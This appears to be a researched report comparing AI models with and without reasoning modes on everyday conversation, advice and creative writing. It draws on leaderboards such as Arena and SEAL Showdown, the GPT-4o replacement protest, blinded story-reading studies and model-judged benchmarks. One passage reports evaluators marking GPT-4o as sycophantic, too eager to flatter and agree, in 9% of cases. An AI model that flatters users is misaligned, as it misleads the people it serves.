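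Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. To show this, the researchers submitted one vision model to Arena twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Both confidence intervals were about ±20 points, so chance easily explains the gap, but a company could have published the 1,069 and withheld the 1,052. With 27 identical versions and intervals of that width, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

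The gains are larger in the paper's simulations, where the versions differ in quality. The paper reports their size inconsistently, giving about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Some of that gain would be real, since a company that picks the highest-scoring version will often get a better model.

The researchers also object to the way Arena distributes votes. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. Companies can train on this data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a training mixture from zero to 70%, their model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

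In April 2025, Meta reached the top of the leaderboard with a customised version of Llama 4 Maverick, different from the one it released, according to the programmer Simon Willison. He quotes Arena's response, a statement about the customised version and a change to its policy. The released Maverick now ranks 237th for creative writing, one place below GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI's smallest model of that generation.

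Arena has since dealt with part of the criticism. In July 2025 it began to give rarer battles more weight, which reduces the effect of unequal sampling on the ratings. Since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public release. These new votes should gradually correct a lucky score. Companies can still tune models to suit Arena's voters, but such models may well deserve their votes on creative writing, where pleasing the reader is much of the task.

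These problems seriously affect comparisons between companies, such as Claude against GPT-6, but affect matched pairs much less. Both Opus 4.7 entries come from the same company, with the same access to Arena's data, and they share the same weights, so Anthropic couldn't have picked a luckier version for only one of them. Arena also added both versions in most pairs to the leaderboard within days of each other, so they faced similar opponents and voters. Exceptions include Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, whose thinking version arrived two months after the other. The problems affect separately trained pairs more, because a developer could tune its chat model for votes and its reasoning model for mathematics. A low rank for the reasoning model would then reflect the developer's priorities, and thinking before writing might have done no harm.

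## Everyday conversation, advice and editing

Arena's creative-writing category leaves out most of the help people want with their own lives, such as job advice, a reply to an awkward email or someone to complain to. SEAL Showdown, Scale AI's voting site, comes closer to covering these uses because its voters compare answers during their own conversations. At its launch in September 2025, it rated three Claude models both with and without thinking, and all three scored higher without it. Scale AI adjusts its ratings for the time voters spend waiting, which makes it harder to tell how much of that result comes from the text of the answers.

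### Votes inside ongoing chats

Showdown's users can decline a comparison before seeing either answer. If they accept, their conversation continues from the winning answer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that coding made up 12.4% of prompts and reasoning problems 4.0%. Most of the rest were questions, chitchat and requests to generate text. Not all of this everyday use is personal. Scale AI's later examples of non-coding prompts include a quiz on plant tissues and a commission structure for a business.

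The voters are contributors to Scale AI's data work in more than 100 countries. They get free access to expensive models instead of pay, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Their median age is 31, and nearly nine in ten have been to university. People who voted fewer than 20 times cast 95% of the votes, so a few enthusiasts can't easily dominate the results.

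The launch ratings for the three Claude pairs were as follows. The last column applies the usual rating formula to the gap.

| Model | Rating without thinking | Rating with thinking | Expected preference rate for no thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1,093.6 | 1,067.2 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,075.0 | 1,032.9 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,065.8 | 1,039.3 | 54% |

The gaps are small but unlikely to be due to chance. Combining the published intervals for Opus 4.1 gives a gap of about 16 to 40 points, or a preference rate of 52% to 56%. The ranges for the other two pairs also exclude 50%.

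The same three models rank higher with thinking enabled than without it on Arena's creative-writing leaderboard, which uses different tasks and adjustments. Arena corrects for length and formatting but, as far as its published method shows, not for loading time.

### Whether to adjust for the wait

Without style control, the Showdown result nearly disappears. Both versions of Opus 4.1 rank second and both versions of Opus 4 rank sixth. Only Sonnet 4 still does better without thinking, in fifth place against seventh. (Versions that share a rank may still differ slightly.)

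Scale AI attributes the change to the thinking versions being slower. When it adjusts only for loading time, Opus 4.1 ranks fourth without thinking and seventh with it, and Opus 4 ranks seventh and ninth. But adjusting only for length also ranks the thinking versions lower, with Opus 4.1 first without thinking and third with it, and Opus 4 third and eighth. For Opus 4, at least, length seems to matter as much as loading time.

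The adjustment for loading time disadvantages thinking models because Showdown's voters tended to prefer the slower answer. Scale AI suggests that people take a long wait as a sign of careful work. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan and Yin, 2026) provides some experimental support for this. Participants waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a model to start answering, in tasks that involved creating something or getting advice. Those who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than the others did. Many participants attributed the delay to the AI deliberating, although some grew frustrated with the long waits or began to doubt the system.

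Delay can also lower ratings. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that longer pauses made people rate conversational characters as less competent and less engaging, and made them less willing to talk to the characters again. People may accept a pause before a page of advice but find it awkward in live conversation. If so, a single correction for waiting time will be too large for some Showdown prompts and too small for others.

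Adjusting ratings for response time makes sense if voters reward the wait itself, but the thinking that caused the wait may also have improved the answer. Suppose the thinking and non-thinking versions of a model each win half the votes against each other, and the thinking version is 20 seconds slower. If the statistical adjustment for 20 seconds is 26 points (an invented figure), the thinking version will be rated 26 points lower, which is about the gap for Opus 4.1. That rating is correct if voters were only impressed by the delay, but if they were responding to a better answer that took the extra 20 seconds to produce, the adjustment has subtracted the benefit of thinking.

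Showdown's votes can't distinguish these cases, but an evaluator could do so by holding back the faster answer until both were ready. Without that test, we can only say that the effect of thinking on the text of these three models probably lies between the two sets of results, from no difference to a loss of a few percentage points. The unadjusted ranks are more relevant to someone choosing a setting for daily use, since they will have to wait for the answers anyway.

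### Later models and higher effort

In November 2025 Scale AI added two newer Claude pairs and published ranks both with and without style control.

| Model | Adjusted rank, no thinking | Adjusted rank, thinking | Unadjusted rank, no thinking | Unadjusted rank, thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 11 | 8 | 11 |
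| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 8 |

In the adjusted ranks, the version without thinking places higher in all five pairs. In the unadjusted ranks, the three older models do slightly better without thinking, while the two 4.5-generation models show almost no difference.

The same update included GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. With style control, it ranked 14th at low effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high. Scale AI concludes that people like GPT-5 less the more it reasons, with or without style control. The ranks without style control support this only weakly, since low and medium effort tie at 18th and high effort is 20th. GPT-5 Chat shared first place with style control, but it and GPT-5 differ in more than reasoning. Scale AI also points out that OpenAI optimised the reasoning version for developer uses such as coding and agents.

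In a separate test, Scale AI then asked annotators to write prompts that would bring out differences between GPT-5 and its rivals. The win rates exclude ties, and Scale AI mentions no style adjustment. Each Claude model faced GPT-5 both with and without thinking, which allows an indirect comparison of the two modes. Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5 in 74% of votes without thinking and 69% with it. Opus 4 won 65% either way, and Sonnet 4 won 65% without thinking and 66% with it. Each figure is based on only about 80 votes, so a five-point difference means little, but these results give no sign that thinking made Claude more popular.

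Results from 2026 are similar. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, lists Showdown's top five on a page with entries up to May of that year. Claude Opus 4.7 has 1,063.1 points with thinking and 1,062.2 without, so voters would be expected to prefer the thinking version 50.1% of the time. Each version had between 5,000 and 6,200 votes, too few to rule out a real difference of a few points, and Scale Labs doesn't state on the page whether style control applies. Arena's creative-writing votes gave almost the same result for this model, with 51.0% for thinking.

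Claude Opus 4.6, listed without a thinking label, and the chat version of GPT-5.2 have the two highest scores on the Showdown list, but they lead Opus 4.7 by only seven or eight points. Still, reasoning models were not clearly the best liked for everyday conversation in spring 2026, whereas they hold the top places in Arena's creative-writing table.

### Thinking helps more on hard prompts

Scale AI also sorted the votes between thinking and non-thinking versions of Claude by prompt difficulty. The thinking versions won more often on difficult prompts. There was little difference on easier ones, and difficult prompts were too rare to change the overall ranking. This fits the idea that the thinking versions win votes mainly by getting more answers right.

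A language model rated difficulty on a five-point scale, based on how much education a person would need to answer correctly. Naming the capital of France is at the bottom, a business analysis of large companies is in the middle, and olympiad mathematics is at the top. Writing a first letter to a father after ten years of silence would probably be rated easy, because it requires little education.

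Scale AI's separate rankings for coding show the same pattern. On coding prompts, both versions of Opus 4.1 ranked first. On all other prompts, the version without thinking ranked first and the thinking version fifth. Sonnet 4 ranked first and fourth for coding, but third and ninth for the rest. Part of this may be an artefact of fewer votes on coding prompts, which make the intervals wider. Because the ranking counts only clear losses, wider intervals bunch models near the top. But bunching doesn't so easily explain why DeepSeek-R1 ranked sixth for coding and 17th for other prompts, while the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 12th and 13th.

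Arena has tested the same idea on a much larger set of models. In November 2025 it introduced a category containing only the hardest prompts from expert users. Its analysis *Studying the Frontier*, based on data from 1 December, compares the ratings of 139 models on general and expert prompts, including only models rated above 1,300. The 42 thinking models gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, and the 97 non-thinking models lost a median of 9. That 24-point difference would raise a model's expected share of an otherwise even vote from 50% to about 53.5%.

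The thinking and non-thinking models aren't matched pairs, and the non-thinking group contains many older and smaller models. Google's non-thinking models, for example, lost 29 points on average, but that average includes its small open Gemma models, which lost between 33 and 70. Age and size could explain much of the difference between the groups.

Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, gained more on expert prompts without thinking (85 points, the most of any model) than with it (52 points), a 33-point shift towards the version that answers directly. The size of this shift is uncertain, because Arena gives no confidence intervals for these figures and expert votes must be scarcer than general ones. But this is the clearest matched pair in the analysis, and it contradicts the rule that thinking helps once questions get hard enough. Perhaps Opus 4.5 was already strong enough to answer most of the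 expert prompts without thinking.

The two models from OpenAI's 2024 test fit the rule better. On expert prompts, o1-preview lost 11 points, while the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT lost 18 and other versions lost 29 to 39. On these harder questions, o1-preview therefore gained only seven points on the ChatGPT version, but 18 to 28 on the others. The same difference between tasks may explain why OpenAI's trainers preferred o1-preview for mathematics but not for personal writing.

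Most personal requests are not hard in this sense. Writing a toast for a retiring colleague or a message cancelling dinner doesn't require a degree, so on this evidence thinking should change readers' votes very little. Requests for advice vary more. Someone who has lost her job might ask how to tell her parents, which Scale AI's classifier would presumably rate as easy. She might then ask whether to take her severance pay this tax year or next, and a model that works through the figures first could well give a better answer. Averages that put both questions in one "advice" category will hide this difference.

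### The protest over GPT-4o

The best-known public reaction to a change of chat model came in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave no notice, as Willison recorded, and old GPT-4o chats opened in GPT-5. When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back a few days later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people cared about the things they liked in it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI adjusts GPT-5 personality after user pushback* (2025).

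The protest does not show that users disliked reasoning, because many of the replies they found cold may have come from GPT-5's fast model rather than its thinking one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a system of several models, with a router that sent each message to either a fast model or a thinking one. The router also failed for part of launch day, and Altman said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

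*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Lai also found that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a campaign about users' rights. Some posts criticised GPT-5's writing as less creative, but one of them praised both GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 for their creativity.

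Only 381 accounts wrote those posts, so they can't represent ChatGPT's users in general. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) took a wider view and found that 27.2% of posts on that Reddit forum in the week after the launch complained about the new version, the removal of GPT-4o or lost conversations. About three in ten of those complaints involved emotional engagement with the model. A smaller study, *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), classed 78% of 74 Japanese posts and 38% of 76 English posts as expressions of emotional attachment. Only six of those 150 posts mainly compared the models' performance.

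That September, OpenAI's Nick Turley announced that ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 in the middle of a conversation about sensitive and emotional topics, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Users who resented the switch had reason to dislike the new model's replies, whatever they said. Because these users knew which model they had lost, their complaints can't show which replies they would choose if they didn't know which model wrote them.

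Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, ran a blinded test soon after the launch. It asked 490 paid evaluators to bring up subjects such as sensitive life advice, or to vent or chat, and to compare replies from the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o and from GPT-5 Chat. Across 850 conversations, they preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time and GPT-5 43%, with 9% ties. Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but excluding ties, GPT-4o's rate is 52.7% (95% interval 49% to 56%), so the evaluators may have had no overall preference.

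Evaluators marked GPT-4o as sycophantic (too eager to flatter and agree) in 9% of cases and GPT-5 in 2%. They found GPT-5 more professional, sometimes to the point of detachment, and disliked that both models tended to offer bulleted solutions to someone who only wanted to complain. Neither model reasons before it answers, so the difference in warmth that people noticed in August could arise without reasoning. OpenAI's choices about tone in post-training are a more likely cause.

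An informal blind-voting website had a different winner. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* reported that a slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5, again in its version without thinking. The site's anonymous creator had told both models to write short answers without formatting, which removed some of the habits that Surge AI's evaluators commented on. But people chose whether to post their results, so the evidence is little more than anecdotal.

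### Advice, emotional support and editing since then

Researchers have since run better-controlled studies of emotional support, mostly to compare AI with people. In *HEART* (2026), blinded raters compared human and model replies to the same support conversations. Several leading models approached or surpassed the average human reply in perceived empathy. *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (2025) included both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in its human evaluation, and raters scored the large models above human supporters on all five measures. Because GPT-4o and R1 come from different companies and the raters saw single replies taken out of their conversations, a difference between the two models' scores would be weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

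In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked with either an AI or a person for about a dozen exchanges, then rated the support and the quality of the advice. AI had an advantage only when people had chosen it. This may help explain why GPT-4o's users reacted so badly to a replacement that blinded evaluators liked nearly as much. It also suggests a limit to blind voting on personal tasks, since voters who don't know which model is answering haven't chosen to confide in it.

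The advice people like may also not be the advice that helps them. Surge AI runs a leaderboard for everyday use on which doctors, lawyers and engineers grade the answers. It aims to reward advice that leaves a person better off a month later. Reasoning might raise a model's scores more with these judges than with ordinary voters, because experts are more likely to notice a wrong dosage or a missed legal deadline.

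None of these studies compares the same model with and without thinking. For editing, no human comparison since OpenAI's 2024 chart seems to do so either, so that chart remains the main direct evidence. Showdown may already have collected the votes needed for such a comparison. Its voters know what their own drafts are supposed to achieve, and Scale AI's classifier labels rewriting requests separately, but the company has published rankings only for coding and non-coding prompts.

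## Blinded readers comparing short stories

Unlike public voting sites, researchers who recruit their own readers can fix the premise and length and show two finished stories without the models' reasoning. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a study of this kind with only seven readers. They leaned towards GPT-5 over GPT-4o, but towards DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, over DeepSeek-R1. The study's two published versions differ on how much can be concluded from these votes.

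### Sixty pairs of stories

The researchers chose 20 premises, 15 from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts and five from Reedsy, a site for writers. They used only Reddit posts newer than the models' training data, so that the data could not include those premises or stories based on them. In one premise, a dragon kidnaps a maid instead of a princess and comes home to find its treasure neatly sorted.

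For each premise, the researchers paired a story by R1 with one by V3. They also paired GPT-5 with GPT-4o twice, once with GPT-5 setting its own reasoning length ("auto") and once with it at high effort. Every model received the same opening instruction, which described it as a prize-winning author of emotionally rich stories. The researchers asked for 500 words, generated each story up to ten times and kept the version closest to that length.

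The seven readers were undergraduates in English and psychology, chosen from 70 applicants and paid $100 each. They had a week to read all 60 pairs. For each pair they answered six questions by choosing one of the two stories, with no ties allowed, for a total of 2,520 choices (7 × 60 × 6). One question asked which story they preferred overall. The other five came from the Psychological Depth Scale, which *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) condensed from 143 criteria in 95 articles and books. The scale covers authenticity (does the story feel true to human experience?), emotion provocation (does it stir strong feelings?), empathy (does the reader identify with the characters?), engagement (does it hold attention?) and narrative complexity (are the plot and characters rich?).

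### What the readers preferred

The table shows how often readers chose the reasoning model's story. Each figure comes from 140 choices. An asterisk means that the 95% interval in the November version of the study excludes 50%.

| Question | R1 over V3 | GPT-5 (auto) over GPT-4o | GPT-5 (high) over GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall preference | 42.9% | 60.0% | 62.9% |
| Emotion provocation | 61.4%* | 70.7%* | 62.9% |
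| Empathy | 52.9% | 68.6%* | 69.3%* |
| Engagement | 39.3% | 58.6% | 65.0%* |
| Authenticity | 47.9% | 55.7% | 52.1% |
| Narrative complexity | 58.6% | 55.0% | 52.9% |

GPT-5 did best on empathy and emotion provocation, although many of the users who protested the loss of GPT-4o had called GPT-5 cold. They were describing its conversation, not its fiction, but the result is some evidence that GPT-5 can write with feeling.

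Readers found R1's stories more moving than V3's, and perhaps more complex, but they also found them less engaging and more often preferred V3 overall. One reader complained that an R1 story "takes too long to reach the prompt". R1's stories were 95 words longer on average, but among the DeepSeek pairs, R1 did not get fewer votes when the difference in length was bigger. R1's mixed results may also be partly luck, since about one of the 18 intervals in the table would exclude 50% by chance even if readers had no preferences.

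The DeepSeek pair is the closer test of reasoning because the two models share a base model. But neither version of the study identifies its releases of V3 and R1. Both cite DeepSeek's original technical report on V3, though researchers often cite such a report for later releases too. The release matters because on Arena R1 ranks above the original V3 but below its March 2025 update. If the readers saw stories from the original V3, their votes lean the opposite way from Arena's. If they saw stories from the update, the two sources agree, and V3's lead may come from better chat training rather than the absence of reasoning.

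The two GPT-5 settings are the only comparison in the study that uses a single set of weights. GPT-5 averaged 7,846 reasoning tokens per story on auto and 11,606 at high effort, about 1.5 times as many. Its preference rate over GPT-4o was 2.9 points higher at high effort, a difference of four votes in 140. Readers didn't compare the two settings directly, and each was paired with a different set of GPT-4o stories, so a gap this small is almost no evidence that the extra reasoning helped. Both settings also involved a lot of reasoning, since even on auto GPT-5 wrote roughly ten reasoning tokens for each token of story. The study couldn't test GPT-5 without reasoning because the version it used had no such setting.

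### Two intervals for the same votes

The September version of the study reports that readers "modestly preferred" GPT-5. The November version reports the same votes but finds no significant overall preference in any of the three comparisons.

| Comparison | Votes for the reasoning model | September interval | November interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (auto) over GPT-4o | 84 of 140 | 52.6–69.5% | 43.4–77.5% |
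| GPT-5 (high) over GPT-4o | 88 of 140 | 55.9–72.7% | 45.7–80.8% |
| R1 over V3 | 60 of 140 | 33.7–50.9% | 27.4–57.5% |

The Wilson formula gives GPT-5 (auto) an interval of 52% to 68%, which is probably too narrow because the formula assumes that the 140 votes are independent. Each reader cast 20 votes and each pair of stories received seven, and a reader who likes GPT-5's style will tend to vote for it repeatedly.

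Both versions say they allow for this, and they give the same formula:

log-odds of choosing the reasoning model = overall tendency + effect of the pair + effect of the reader

Only the November version states that the researchers fitted the formula by maximum likelihood and names the software. The September version's interval for GPT-5 (auto) is only about a point wider than it would be if the votes were independent, so the September calculation presumably underestimated how much readers differ.

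The individual readers' figures make it possible to check this by hand. The seven readers chose GPT-5 (auto) in 30%, 50%, 55%, 55%, 60%, 80% and 90% of pairs. The mean is 60% and the standard deviation is 19.8 points. If every reader had the same 60% tendency, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 11 points over 20 pairs, so the readers really do seem to differ. Treating each reader as a single observation gives

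60 ± 2.45 × 19.8/√7 = 60 ± 18

where 2.45 is the multiplier for a 95% interval from seven observations. The result, 42% to 78%, is very close to the November interval. The September version also contained a warning. Its main method found 11 of the 18 results in the table significant, but when the researchers resampled the readers instead, only five were, the same number as in November.

The right interval depends on whether the claim is about these seven readers or about readers in general. When the researchers kept the same seven readers and resampled only the story pairs, GPT-5 came out ahead in at least 99.9% of the resamples. That makes it fairly safe to conclude that this group, taken together, would also prefer GPT-5's stories on other premises of the same kind, but not that another seven students would. Most people who cite the 60% figure will want to make a claim about readers in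 general, and the November interval is the right one for that.

The same problem limits what the study could have found. The researchers estimate that it had an 80% chance of detecting a preference about 13 points away from 50% in one comparison, or a difference of 18 points between two comparisons. Those estimates allow for differences between story pairs but not between readers. With readers as varied as they were for GPT-5 (auto), the 13 points become about 21, so the true preference rate would have to be around 71%. A rough formula for the number of readers needed, if each reads 20 pairs, is

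readers = (2.8 × 19.8 / distance from 50% in points)²

The study would have needed about 30 readers to detect a true preference of 60%, and more than 300 to detect one of 53%, which is typical when thinking and non-thinking versions are compared on Arena.

### Taste or carelessness

The readers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would predict. The usual measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On overall preference, two readers chose the same story 51.9% of the time and disagreed 48.1% of the time. Chance alone would give about 50% disagreement, so alpha is 1 − 48.1/50, or 0.038. Alpha averages 0.070 over all six questions and is highest for empathy, at 0.186.

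This agreement is low even for literary judgements. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five literature students ranked poems blind and reached an agreement of 0.378. Their task was easier because one of the three poems in each set was usually worse than the others. Harel-Canada and colleagues reported 0.72 for the Psychological Depth Scale itself, with five students rating 97 stories. Those stories came from Reddit users and 2023 models, several of which were weak, so they varied much more in quality.

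However, the fall from 0.72 to 0.070 probably exaggerates the contrast. The November version calculates the reliability of a single reader as 0.24 for the 2024 ratings and 0.08 for the new ones. For the average of five readers, the figures are 0.60 and 0.27. An alpha of 0.72 is hard to reconcile with a single-reader reliability of 0.24, because both describe how closely individual readers agree. The reliability figures are the better comparison because they use the same method for both studies, and they still show a large drop.

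The researchers argue that agreement was low because the readers had different tastes, not because they weren't paying attention. Reading-time checks found a steady pace, with medians per pair between 108 and 418 seconds. Removing any one reader changed the overall result by at most 4.1 points. For six of the seven readers, choices on at least one of the five qualities matched their overall choices well (Cohen's kappa, another agreement measure, was between 0.47 and 0.83), which wouldn't happen if they had answered each question at random.

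Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A reader who picked a story on a whim and then also ticked it for engagement would appear consistent. The researchers point out that all seven readers agreed on three pairs, choosing R1 once, V3 once and GPT-5 once. But seven people tossing coins would all agree about once in 64 tries, so pure guessing would produce about one such pair in 60, and three isn't many more. Three readers also reported fatigue. One thought it would have changed their answers, and the other two said "maybe".

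The fastest reader took a median of 108 seconds over two stories of about 530 words each, which is nearly 600 words a minute even before allowing time to answer six questions. The researchers explain that this person is an English major and a professional reader. The votes are better evidence, and they rule out guessing, though not skimming. Someone who guessed would choose GPT-5 about half the time, but this reader chose it in 80% of pairs on auto and 75% at high effort.

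The best evidence for taste is that readers differed consistently from one another. One reader chose the reasoning model in 80% of all 60 pairs and another in 36.7%, a gap far too wide to be chance. On one pair that split the group four to three, the first reader called a story "very cute" and the second called the same story "very nonsensical". *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), an analysis of five public datasets, also found that readers' preferences between stories fall into distinct profiles, strongly related to their expertise. One profile, made up mostly of lay readers, favours accessible text and rich language.

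The researchers also group their seven readers by which qualities best predicted their overall choice. Two relied mainly on engagement and authenticity, for example, while another two gave weight to nearly every quality. These groups are only suggestive, because each reader's profile consists of six numbers estimated from 60 choices. Seven readers are enough to show that tastes differ, but not what kinds of reader exist, how common each kind is, or how much of the disagreement was noise. The September version is more careful and lists noise, taste and the limits of the scale as possible causes. Showing the readers some pairs a second time would have helped to separate these causes, since a reader with settled tastes should usually make the same choice again.

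### The model judges

The researchers also had language models judge the stories. They built the judge from versions of Llama and Qwen, two families of open models. For each of the five qualities, they used the configuration whose scores best matched the 2024 readers' ratings. The judge scored each story separately from 1 to 5 on every quality, and the story with the higher average won the pair. On the 2024 stories, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.644 with the human ratings, which is probably too high because the researchers used the same stories to choose the configurations.

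On the new stories, the judge chose the reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs (98.3%), while the readers gave it 55.2% of their votes. The judge chose GPT-5 every time and R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. The overall percentages aren't quite comparable, because the judge gives one verdict per pair and the readers cast seven votes. But if each reader independently had a 55.2% chance of choosing the reasoning model, a majority of the seven would choose it in about 61% of pairs, so the difference in counting explains only a small part of the gap.

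In one pair, the premise was to hide something until the very end. GPT-4o wrote about a young woman looking at a photograph, who turns out to be mourning her brother. GPT-5's story is addressed to someone packing up a family home, and only the last line reveals that the narrator is the house. All seven readers chose GPT-4o's story for empathy, and five preferred it overall, though five also found GPT-5's more engaging. The judge scored GPT-5's story higher on every quality and gave it full marks on four of the five. It also favoured R1 in the pair where all seven readers had preferred V3.

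Sentence length seems to explain part of the preference for the reasoning models' stories. GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter on average than GPT-4o's, and across all 120 stories, the judge tended to give higher engagement scores to those with shorter sentences (a correlation of −0.70). But R1 and V3 wrote sentences of almost the same length, and the judge still nearly always chose R1. Familiarity doesn't explain the preference, because the reasoning model's story was the less predictable one in every pair, as measured with one of the Llama models.

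The five configurations all leaned the same way, but three of them used the same Llama model. Agreement between model judges is also weak evidence that people would agree with them. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), three model judges had reliability of 0.86 to 0.94 on measures such as creativity and surprise, while non-expert readers of the same stories had 0.43 to 0.71. Public writing benchmarks that rely on model judges could have the same bias, even if their scores look stable.

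The human readers also tended to give GPT-5 a larger share of their votes the more it shortened its sentences relative to GPT-4o (a correlation of −0.55 between the difference in sentence length and GPT-5's share). This is only an association, and shorter sentences may go with other changes that readers liked. Still, GPT-5's lead could be partly due to style, and OpenAI could presumably train a non-reasoning model to write short sentences too.

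### Reasoning trained on novels

A smaller study, *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025), made a cleaner matched comparison and found a result more favourable to reasoning. It used a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to write the next chapter of recently published novels from summaries of the story, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. In one condition, the model wrote the chapter directly. In another, it first reasoned about the material and drew up a detailed plan. In a third, a copy of the model trained to reason wrote the plan, and the original model wrote the chapter. The original model wrote the prose in all three conditions, so only the plan could make a difference.

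Gurung and Lapata also found a way to train reasoning on fiction without asking anyone to rate it. They had the real next chapter and could measure how well the model predicted its words, using perplexity, which is lower when the prediction is better. The reward depended on how much the plan helped:

improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100

As a hypothetical example, a plan that lowered perplexity from 20 to 19.6 would be a 2% improvement, enough for the full reward. A plan that improved perplexity by less than 0.05% received no reward. The method assumes that a plan which makes a published author's chapter more predictable will also help the model write a better chapter of its own.

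People who work in creative writing then compared the chapters. They preferred chapters written from an untrained plan to those written without a plan 66.7% of the time. They preferred chapters written from a trained plan to those written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to those written from an untrained plan 64.7% of the time. The chapters from trained plans were about as long as those written without a plan, so length doesn't explain the preference.

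Each rate comes from at most 20 judgements, one for each of five chapters from each of four novels. If the judgements are independent, the interval is roughly 45% to 83% for untrained planning and 55% to 90% for trained planning. It is also puzzling that trained plans hardly changed the votes on plot (52.9%), where a plan ought to help most, but did much better on creativity (81.2%) and language (80.0%).

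These results don't contradict the readers who leaned towards V3 over R1. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning largely on problems with checkable answers, while Gurung and Lapata trained theirs on novels. A chapter of about 1,500 words that has to fit an existing plot also needs more planning than a 500-word story. The writing model was weak enough that readers in early tests almost always preferred the real chapters to its output, so it may have had more to gain from a plan than a leading model would. Training helped a 3B version of the model less, which Gurung and Lapata take as a sign that larger models learn more useful reasoning, but two small models can't show whether that continues at the size of GPT-5.

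## Creative-writing benchmarks scored by models and by expert writers

Recruiting readers is slow and expensive, so most public writing benchmarks use a model judge. In the study with seven student readers, such a judge chose the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, far more often than the readers did. Reasoning models also lead the public benchmarks, but which ones score highest varies by benchmark, and in most of the published matched pairs thinking changes the score very little.

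### How EQ-Bench rates a story

EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 has 32 prompts. Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI* describes them as aimed at known weak spots of language models, such as humour, romance, spatial awareness and unusual points of view. A model answers each prompt three times, which gives 96 pieces. According to CodeSOTA, a site that catalogues benchmarks, the temperature is 0.7, which allows some randomness in word choice, and min_p is 0.1, which excludes any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. Using three attempts reduces the effect of one lucky draft, but the rating still depends on only 32 prompts.

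A Claude model then judges the pieces in two stages, first scoring each one against a rubric and then comparing it with pieces by other models. The comparisons use nine criteria, according to *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026). They include character, originality, coherence and how well the piece follows the prompt. Three others are avoiding clichés, avoiding verbosity and avoiding "poetic overload". For each criterion, the judge picks the better piece and rates how much better it is. EQ-Bench converts these results into ratings using a version of Glicko-2, a rating method from chess, that gives more credit for wide wins than for narrow ones.

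The second stage compares stories directly because a model judge tends to give similar marks to all competent stories. A direct comparison may still separate two stories that both get 8 out of 10. The drawback is that a rating depends on the opponents, so anyone who runs the benchmark independently needs EQ-Bench's file of past results to get a rating comparable with the public ones.

The choice of judge matters too. CodeSOTA lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, but the sample command in EQ-Bench's instructions uses Claude Sonnet 4, and the two models may well score the same writing differently.

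### WritingBench and Mazur's short stories

According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, an aggregator page that also describes related benchmarks, WritingBench has 1,239 requests in six domains: literature and art, academic and engineering writing, finance and business, politics and law, education, and advertising. For each request, one model writes five criteria specific to the task, and a second model trained as a critic scores the answer against them. In the benchmark's own validation, this approach agreed with human judgements 84% of the time, compared with 67% and 58% for two versions with fixed criteria.

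None of WritingBench's six domains is personal writing, so a model could score very well by writing good legal summaries and marketing plans and still write a poor letter to a grieving friend.

Lech Mazur's benchmark has a narrower task. Each model writes 500 stories of 400 to 500 words, and each story must include ten assigned elements, among them a character, an object, a setting and a motivation. Ecosyste.ms' *LLM Creative Story-Writing Benchmark*, a copy of Mazur's project description from March 2025, gives one set that includes a time refugee from a forgotten empire, an embroidered tablecloth and an atom-powered lighthouse. Six language models graded every story from 0 to 10 on 16 questions, six about matters such as plot and character and ten about how well the story uses each element.

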